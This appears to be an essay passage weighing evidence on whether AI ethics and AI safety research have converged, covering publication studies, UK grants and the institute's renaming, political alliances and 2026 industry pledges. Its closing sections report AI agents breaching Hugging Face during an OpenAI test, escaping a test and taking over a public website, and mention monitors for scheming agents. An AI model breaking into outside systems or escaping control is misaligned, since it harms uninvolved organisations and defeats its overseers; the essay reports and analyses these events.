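Co-authorship data show whether researchers work together, but not whether they study the same problems separately. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the subjects of 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers came from every AIES and FAccT conference since the two began in 2018. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so the safety papers, which include preprints, came from an earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. One of the two authors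 read the titles and abstracts and assigned each paper to up to three categories.

They found several problems that both fields study, often for different reasons:

| Shared problem | Main concern in ethics | Main concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that nobody can explain | Giving people usable explanations and holding someone accountable after a failure | Understanding a model's workings well enough to prevent the failure |
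| Poor benchmarks | Whether tests capture fairness | Whether tests capture robustness, misuse and uncontrolled capabilities |
| Weak governance | Who is liable for harm | Whether systems stay reliable throughout their use |
| Undisclosed training data | Where the data came from and who owns it | How the data affects what a model can do and what it memorises |
| Conditions that change after training | Whether decisions remain fair | Whether performance gets worse |

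Both fields also try to learn what people value and build it into AI systems, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider perhaps the most striking overlap in the fields' methods. But the two fields may investigate the same error for different reasons. In the case of Robert Williams, whom police arrested after a mistaken face match, an ethics researcher might want an explanation that Williams could use to challenge the match, while a safety researcher might want to find out what inside the model produced the error.

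Other problems belong almost entirely to one field. Ethics researchers study the algorithmic management of workers, unequal effects of climate change and people's ability to appeal automated decisions. Safety researchers study systems that improve themselves or collude with one another, and outsiders who tamper with the rewards a system learns from. Their methods also differ. Ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects, which safety researchers hardly ever do. Only safety researchers monitor a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

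The labels also show some interest in the idea that smaller harms accumulate. "Accumulative systemic risks" occurs 114 times, compared with 34 for systems that resist being shut down. However, Kasirzadeh proposed the accumulative hypothesis, and a second annotator without that background might have used the label less.

### Signs that safety is moving towards ethics

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also tested whether the fields are becoming more alike. They used a program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two lists are, on a scale from −1 to 1. They compared each year's safety papers with the average of all the ethics papers, and each year's ethics papers with the average of all the safety papers.

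AI safety and AI ethics grew more similar over the years, and safety moved more than ethics did. Critics from AI ethics would expect the opposite if safety researchers were drawing ethics away from its own questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh show the trend in a graph but do not say how large it is.

Similar wording does not prove that researchers share the same concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making scientific prose more uniform, which would make safety and ethics abstracts more alike even if the research did not change. Researchers in both fields have also turned to language models since 2022. A safety paper on jailbreaks and an ethics paper on stereotypes now share much of their vocabulary because they describe the same products, whereas in 2018 they might have described a simulated robot and a lending program. Researchers could check for these effects by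 comparing the papers' research questions, with two people labelling each paper independently and without knowing its year or venue.

How researchers define AI safety also affects how similar it looks to AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), examined 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The largest of its eight groups dealt with noisy or unusual data, while the smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers on corrigibility and existential risk. The review concludes that AI safety continues older work in engineering and that people should not equate it with preventing extinction.

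This conclusion partly reflects how the review searched for papers. It looked for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering. It left out web forums and most preprints, where much work on existential risk appears. The review is good evidence that many engineers study safety without any interest in extinction, but it provides little evidence about whether people who worry about extinction have broadened their work.

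### Four modes of engagement

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways for researchers to deal with the tension between the fields. To see how common each is, they had a language model score the full text of 3,536 papers on how directly each paper engages with the other field and how far it combines ideas from both.

| Mode | What researchers do | Possible benefit | Danger | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
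| Radical confrontation | Try to discredit the other side | Exposes whose evidence and whose definitions carry authority | Personal attacks and caricature | 32 |
| Disengagement | Avoid the disagreement | Leaves time for concrete work and avoids political trouble | Leaves caricatures unchallenged | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Share conferences and coalitions but divide the subjects between them | Presents a united front to regulators | Neglects problems that fall between the fields | 72 |
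| Critical bridging | State the disagreements openly and work together on shared problems | Lets each side use the other's knowledge | May hide conflicts that compromise cannot resolve | 59 |

About 95% of papers fall under disengagement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as deliberate, but the scores record only whether a paper discusses the other field, so the 95% may include papers on topics such as noisy data whose authors never considered the dispute. Among the remaining 163 papers, those from ethics were more likely to be confrontational, while those from safety were more likely to show coexistence or bridging.

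"Bridging" can mean connecting the communities, reconciling their moral outlooks or working on shared problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for working on shared problems. The communities have different funders and priorities, so a merger may not be feasible. It may not be desirable either, since separate groups can pursue lines of research that a single group would abandon. Researchers can work together on a problem such as poor benchmarks without agreeing about the value of future generations, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh expect this work to bring the communities closer later.

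This resembles Stix and Maas's proposal for policy agreements, but applied to research. The overlap in subjects shows that suitable problems exist, but not that the two communities will work on them together. Roytburg and Miller's results give reason to doubt that they will, because most researchers still don't choose co-authors from the other community despite years of shared interest in explaining models. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also accept that confrontation may work better where compromise would let companies use either field for publicity.

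They did not include "sociotechnical AI safety" as a separate category in the comparison because they found it unclear what the term meant in practice or how such work differed from existing safety research. Their results therefore describe the two fields that this work was supposed to connect, but not the work itself.

### Harm to people in safety papers

A third study counts something closer to what Lazar and Nelson had asked for. *Whose Safety?*, which Silva (2026) wrote with Serena Oduro of Data & Society, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its narrow definition of safety covers the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems, as in the risk policies of the leading AI companies, and excludes general work on reliability.

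Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), and overtook ethics papers that year. The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people or social groups barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–22 (about 17 papers) to 11.3% in 2023–25 (about 229 papers). Among ethics papers, it was 78% over the whole period. Because the early count is small, the true rate for safety papers in 2020–22 could plausibly have been anywhere from about 7% to 16%, but the data would still have shown a large shift towards the concerns of AI ethics.

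Safety researchers also still use different evidence from ethics researchers. Only 1.1% of safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5% of ethics papers, and 0.4% audited a system, compared with 4.9%. Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race, which 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in the language of safety, even though some of the others were about harm caused by safety measures, such as toxicity filters that treat speakers of African American English unfairly.

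Silva and Oduro acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, under which most research on social bias in language models counts as ethics. If an alignment researcher had read Lazar and Nelson and started to study discrimination, the new papers would probably have counted as ethics and the safety figures would not have changed. The study is therefore better evidence of what researchers call safety than of what individual researchers chose to study.

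Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about the catastrophic-risk topics of AI control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Laboratories publish much of their work on these topics outside conferences, so this figure is a poor measure of the total amount of such work. But it suggests that a count of "safety" papers is an equally poor measure of catastrophic-risk research.

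### Converging subjects and separate co-authors

The finding that safety papers are becoming more like ethics papers is compatible with the finding that safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. People choose co-authors mostly from their own departments, laboratories and circles of friends, but they can take up a new subject by reading about it, or because a new product forces everyone to deal with it. The laboratory trial with novices and the persuasion experiments, for example, seem to draw little on the sociotechnical literature.

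The studies also cover different periods and measure different things. Roytburg and Miller combined six years of collaborations in a single network, so older ones could hide a recent increase in joint work. They excluded citations, which would show whether researchers read the other side's work even if they never co-author papers with that side. A safety researcher who adopts a fairness test from a FAccT paper and cites it has learned from AI ethics without creating a link in the network.

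The combined evidence suggests that the two fields study many of the same products and technical problems but share fewer methods and projects. An interpretability researcher in each field may now examine the same language model with the same software, but the ethics researcher is still much more likely to ask the people affected by the model what went wrong.

### A year-by-year test of the 2023 calls

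According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety widened in response to its critics to include topics such as system safety. That may be right, but neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh can show that the 2023 calls had any effect. The co-authorship study does not report results by year. The study of topics compares years and reports a general rise in similarity, but it does not test for a change after 2023 or include a comparison with fields that received no such call. *AI Safety for Everyone* ended its search on 1 November 2023, less than four months after Lazar and Nelson's article and before most researchers could have published a response.

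A better test would label researchers by their papers up to 2022 and then follow the same people. A safety researcher who later took up ethics would still count as a safety researcher, and vice versa. The test would count only new collaborations each year, since people who already work together tend to continue. Papers take months to write and review, so an effect of the 2023 calls would be unlikely to appear before 2024.

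The count would also have to allow for the growth of AI safety. In an invented example, safety researchers fill 30% of the places in new co-author pairs in 2022, and ethics researchers fill 70%. Random mixing would make 42% of pairs cross between the fields, but 14% do. By 2025 the split is 55% to 45%, and 16.5% of pairs cross, compared with 49.5% under random mixing. Joint work seems to have increased, but in both years it is a third of what random mixing would produce, so researchers have become no more willing to work across the divide.

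Even a rise in that ratio could have other causes, such as the spread of language models throughout computer science. The test would therefore need a comparison field, such as computer vision, whose researchers use many of the same tools but were not the target of the 2023 appeals. If new collaborations between ethics and safety researchers increased faster from 2024 onwards than those between ethics and computer vision researchers, and had not already been doing so before 2023, that would be reasonable evidence that the appeals had an effect.

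For the research itself to converge, the content of the papers would have to change too. Safety researchers would have to study affected people or audit deployed systems more often than they did before 2023, and ethics researchers would have to use methods such as forecasting or monitoring a model's reasoning more often. Citations could show whether the two fields had learned these methods from each other. A change only in the vocabulary of abstracts would more likely mean that both fields had started writing about the same chatbots.

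## Whether funders, laboratories and campaigns changed their priorities

Publication data show what researchers write and with whom, but not who pays them or which of their ideas institutions adopt. Between 2024 and October 2026, governments, companies and campaigners changed much of what they did about AI. Sociotechnical arguments clearly influenced one of these changes, a British grant programme, but other causes better explain most of the rest.

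### Britain's grants for systemic safety

In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, announced grants for research on "systemic AI safety". The government argued that AI's risks depend on both the models and the systems and infrastructure in which they operate. Applications opened that October. According to the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase offered £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, with up to £200,000 for each project.

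In *Examples of systemic AI safety projects*, the institute used misinformation as an example to show applicants what it would fund. Helping people to trust genuine content even when AI output is often unreliable was in scope, but training a model to give more accurate answers was not. Some of the suggested questions combined the two communities' concerns. One was how insurers could better price both "ongoing harms that impact specific communities" and rare catastrophes, and another was how existing power dynamics affect people's reliance on AI.

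The body now called the UK AI Security Institute cited work by Weidinger's team, Dobbe, Khlaaf, and Curtis and colleagues in its call for proposals. This is the clearest evidence that sociotechnical research influenced a funder. It also shows that the institute had read Curtis and colleagues' 2024 research agenda months before they posted it on SSRN.

But the citations show only that the people who wrote the call knew this literature, not that the money depended on it. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the government elected that July, said he was focused on speeding up AI adoption and that public trust was central to this. Sociotechnical researchers probably influenced what the grants were for, while the hope of faster adoption helps explain why a new government kept paying for them.

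More than 300 teams applied for grants and 20 received them, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. If every team had asked for the maximum, requests would have totalled more than £60 million, so lack of money probably limited this research more than lack of interest.

Several of the winning projects were sociotechnical. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London studied how workplaces could counter systemic risks. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham studied how to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents, which Curtis and colleagues had also proposed. Other projects were closer to computer science, such as one on confidential computing. The institute also funded work on decision theory to help AI systems make "more aligned choices", although it had said it wanted to study systems rather than models. It expected findings within twelve months,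 but no assessment of the whole programme appears to have been published yet.

### The renaming of the AI Safety Institute

On 14 February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would deal with through other schemes, including one that supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". The government therefore kept funding sociotechnical work on bias, but separately from research on catastrophic risk.

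Kyle also mentioned in his letter that AI models could become dangerous in themselves, as well as through misuse, so the institute's remit still included loss of control.

Fortune (2025) quoted the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, as saying that its focus "from the start has been on security". This is hard to reconcile with eWeek's report that the institute was founded in 2023 to explore "all the risks", including social harms.

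Critics from both communities objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, said he was "deeply concerned" (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). The AI Now Institute (2025) based part of its reply on security, the government's own concern, arguing that the most capable models have security weaknesses that make them a risk in military use. In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an American group that campaigned for AI safety, called the narrower focus potentially dangerous. It pointed out that "security" usually implies an attacker, but a faulty system can do harm without one.

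*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the renaming made it harder for the people affected by decisions about AI to contest them. The institute had been created by ministerial decision, without legislation, so a minister could drop bias from its remit without a vote in Parliament. People who suffered discrimination had no formal way to object.

Neither sociotechnical arguments nor the incidents of 2026 can explain this change. Kyle cited public expectations and rapid progress in capabilities relevant to national security. The political climate probably mattered too, since Britain and the United States declined in the same month to sign the statement other governments had agreed at the Paris AI summit.

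The UK AI Security Institute continued some social research after it was renamed. It announced the 20 grants under its new name. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) lists a study of persuasion with over 76,000 participants and a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers AI's effects on the economy and on people's emotions and relationships. In June 2026 the institute published RealityTest, which tests in five languages whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks.

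Alignment attracted more money than systemic safety. The UK AI Security Institute said in February 2026 that total funding for its Alignment Project had reached £27 million, almost seven times the first phase of the systemic grants. The comparison is inexact because the alignment total includes money from outside partners. Research on how AI influences people still fit the institute's security remit, but research on discrimination by AI no longer did.

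### Other funders, conferences and company teams

Two other calls for proposals kept to established safety topics. Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of catastrophic-risk research, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical AI safety in early 2025 and expected to spend about $40 million. The industry-backed AI Safety Fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees after calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Synthetic content is the closest of these topics to the traditional concerns of AI ethics. One grantee, Apollo Research, planned to build monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their developers.

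The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, has more obviously tried to bring the fields together. Roytburg and Miller wrote their study of co-authorship partly for its members, whom they describe as working where safety, ethics and alignment meet. They found that most researchers collaborate within their own field, but IASEAI was not among the twelve conferences they analysed, so the study cannot show whether IASEAI has made a difference. Even at a shared conference, safety researchers could attend only the sessions on control and ethics researchers only those on discrimination. The same could happen at FAccT when it accepts an occasional session on AI safety.

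Some experts from the two communities now advise on the same publication. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* lists Alondra Nelson and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan as senior advisers alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. This is a change from 2023, when Nelson and Hinton signed rival statements. The mix of advisers may have had little effect on the subject matter, since the update dealt with technical safeguards and risk management.

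Companies cut ethics and trust and safety teams first but later cut catastrophic-risk teams too, so catastrophic-risk research did not simply gain at the expense of ethics. In 2024 OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and later its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such systems. Anthropic kept a team that studies AI's effects on society, but it had set the team up before the 2023 calls for synthesis. Reorganisations can also have many motives, including cost and personal disputes, so these cases are weak evidence about whether anyone's arguments influenced the companies.

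### Alliances in American politics

In 2025 Congress considered banning states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. State officials from both parties opposed the ban, as did unions, child-safety campaigners and groups concerned about catastrophic risk. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. The ban threatened laws on both discrimination and catastrophic risk, so its opponents did not have to agree on which mattered more. This was close to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had recommended in 2021, although nothing indicates that the campaigners got the idea from them.

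A broader alliance with a longer list of demands appeared in 2026. In early January, about 90 political and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel without knowing beforehand who else would attend, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which relays reporting by The Verge. The meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the Future of Life Institute published in March.

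Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the consumer group Public Citizen and several religious organisations among the signatories. Individual signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute.

The signatories addressed present and future dangers in one document. According to The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), they wanted companies to test products for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts, and people to have rights over their data. They also called for a halt to the race to superintelligence until it had broad scientific consensus and strong public support. By contrast, the signatories of the institute's 2023 pause letter had asked for nothing on data or working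 conditions.

The institute had invited technology executives to its 2017 conference at Asilomar, but this time it deliberately excluded the industry. Emilia Javorsky, one of its directors, said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions. Lazar and Nelson make a similar complaint, but she may have reached hers through her own experience of those discussions. Anthony Aguirre, one of the institute's founders, linked the change to the companies' race to build more powerful systems. OpenAI's agents broke into another company only in July, so that incident cannot explain the alliance.

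People affected by AI had a larger role in this initiative than in most of the others, because unions and churches have members who can hold their leaders to account. But the Future of Life Institute convened the meeting and published the text, and nobody from an absent group could veto it.

Some people joined such alliances mainly to prevent extinction. John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that communicates AI risk to the public, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that extinction is his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First argues that existential-risk advocates and people worried about jobs and surveillance have the same worry, which is that unaccountable billionaires are concentrating power. An AI ethics researcher could agree with McCoy and still be wary of Sherman, since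 someone who works on job losses mainly as a means of preventing extinction may stop once he has achieved that goal.

The policy commentator Anton Leicht opposes a popular movement because he fears that a broad campaign will drop existential risk, and that popular demands, such as a ban on new data centres, may not make good policy. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that organised groups will shape the result. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. This gives both views some support, because campaigners who talk only about extinction will struggle to win votes, but their allies will also find extinction the easiest demand to give up.

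The people with the most experience of present harms were still largely absent from the AI safety community. Transformer's examples include women humiliated by fake sexual images and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a few dollars an hour or less. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

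The Center for AI Safety also changed its language. In 2023 it gathered executives' signatures for the statement on extinction. In October 2026 its president, Devin Kim, complained in a centre announcement that AI development had not been subject to "any meaningful democratic input". The centre was supporting Team Human, a campaign by video creators for an international slowdown. Followers could sign the campaign's statement but had no part in writing it. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) reports that the campaign wants governments to monitor specialised chips and create an oversight body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

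### Three proposals from inside the industry

In 2026 people who build advanced AI proposed new restraints on their own work. None of the proposals gave affected publics a formal role.

| | Main request or commitment | Who would set the terms |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | American support for international ways to slow AI development if necessary | Governments and AI companies |
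| Dario Amodei's plan, 12 September | Outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies and countries | At first, each company |
| White House accord, 29 September | Internal controls, an internal checking team, outside auditors and a board committee | Each company |

The July letter came from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies. By 6 October it had 1,386 signatures from AI company staff, according to Diario TI. The signatories wanted governments to develop the technical and legal means to slow AI down, so that no country or company would have to stop alone and hand the lead to a rival. They did not ask for an immediate pause. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν από τις ΗΠΑ συντονισμό για τον ρυθμό ανάπτυξης της AI* (2026) points out that someone would still have to decide what would trigger a slowdown, who would check compliance and when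 the limits would end.

Anthropic said it would organise discussions on AI systems that improve themselves and would include civil-society organisations. This could give outsiders some influence over decisions that are political as well as technical, but Anthropic did not promise them a vote.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to this immediately. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess its training processes as well as its finished models. This is partly sociotechnical, because evaluators could find faults in a company's decision-making that no test of the model would reveal. But the plan covers safety inside AI companies, not how a welfare agency or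 police force later uses their products.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that evaluators who depend on the company's permission will not stay independent. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose large fines. He argues that pay is also a problem. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, for similar work would have a strong reason to apply for a job at Anthropic and to avoid annoying it in the meantime. If evaluators earned as much as Anthropic's staff, their salaries would come from people with money invested in the company.

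The plan could still be useful, even though the objection is a good one. Evaluators with no power to stop a project could still tell the public about an incident that the company would have kept quiet, if their contracts allowed it. A law could also make the voluntary arrangement compulsory, which Amodei says he wants. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, he thought the most effective approach would be to regulate all leading American AI companies, with permanent embedded evaluators.

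President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Its title uses "super intelligence", which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. Truthout's *Trump Rejects AI Regulation as Tech CEOs Sign Voluntary “Self-Policing” Accord* (2026) reports that the accord leaves open turning its steps into law later.

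Nautilus collected several criticisms of the agreement. The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall said that companies could define safety for themselves and would face no consequences for breaking the agreement. The AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky noted that it left "alignment" undefined. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought it amounted to agreeing "not to give the public a voice", and pointed out that it did not mention slowing down.

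In Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026), Representative Yvette Clarke complained of "another closed-door meeting", and a campaigner against data centres compared the industry to an arsonist applying to be a firefighter. These critics asked who should have power over AI, an old question in AI ethics, although most were politicians, campaigners and academics rather than AI ethics organisations.

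### The effect of the 2026 incidents

The strongest rival explanation for the industry's change in attitude is that AI agents had begun to break into real organisations. OpenAI revealed in July that its models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic, Google and Meta later disclosed other incidents. By late September, Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to an Axios report that Common Dreams cites.

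Amodei attributed his change of mind to changes in the technology and did not credit any argument for combining ethics with safety. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, his essay named two warning signs: early evidence that AI was improving itself, and the attack on Hugging Face. He also said the situation had changed since the 2023 pause letter, when models could not act coherently in the world and were "not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating, or cyberattacks".

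In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto attributes the welcome Amodei's essay received partly to the hacks and partly to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose public resignation had brought fears about AI to a wide audience. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also links the call for a slowdown to concern about dangerous new systems, including agents that had attacked another company and taken over a public website.

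The companies' actions are stronger evidence than their explanations, because leaders may have other motives for what they say. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and stood to benefit from rules it already followed. But OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks after its agents behaved in unintended ways, and in September it decided not to release a newer model because of safety concerns. Both decisions delayed it in a race against Anthropic. Three years of argument about a synthesis had not made any leading company stop training a model.

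The remedies also fit the incidents better than they fit the sociotechnical literature. Amodei and the signatories of the accord proposed monitoring, audits and controls on what AI systems can do, which are the obvious response to an agent that has escaped from a test. A company could comply with all four parts of the accord and still sell a biased hiring program. Somebody persuaded by Lazar and Nelson would have wanted outsiders to help set the companies' aims, and might have asked for protection against discrimination or a right of appeal.

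However, the incidents do not explain everything. The British grants and the Pro-Human AI Declaration came before the attack on Hugging Face. The stated reasons for the July letter were the automation of AI research and competition between companies and countries. Amodei also wrote that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom". Krueger had made a similar argument in 2023, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had written about competitive pressure on AI safety in 2019. Their warnings may have prepared people in the industry to see the break-ins as more than a series of technical faults. But people at competing companies can also see competitive pressure for themselves, and Amodei modelled the evaluators on banking supervision.

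People responded differently to the same incidents. Amodei wanted a slowdown, Trump wanted companies to police themselves, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster". People's existing beliefs about companies and governments determined which remedy they preferred. Sociotechnical researchers can contribute more to that dispute than to the question of whether an agent can escape.

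The attack on Hugging Face also harmed an organisation that had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. On the day Trump announced the accord, a legal non-profit in California sued OpenAI over the attack. If the case goes ahead, a court will examine what OpenAI owes to outsiders, a question the accord leaves to the company.
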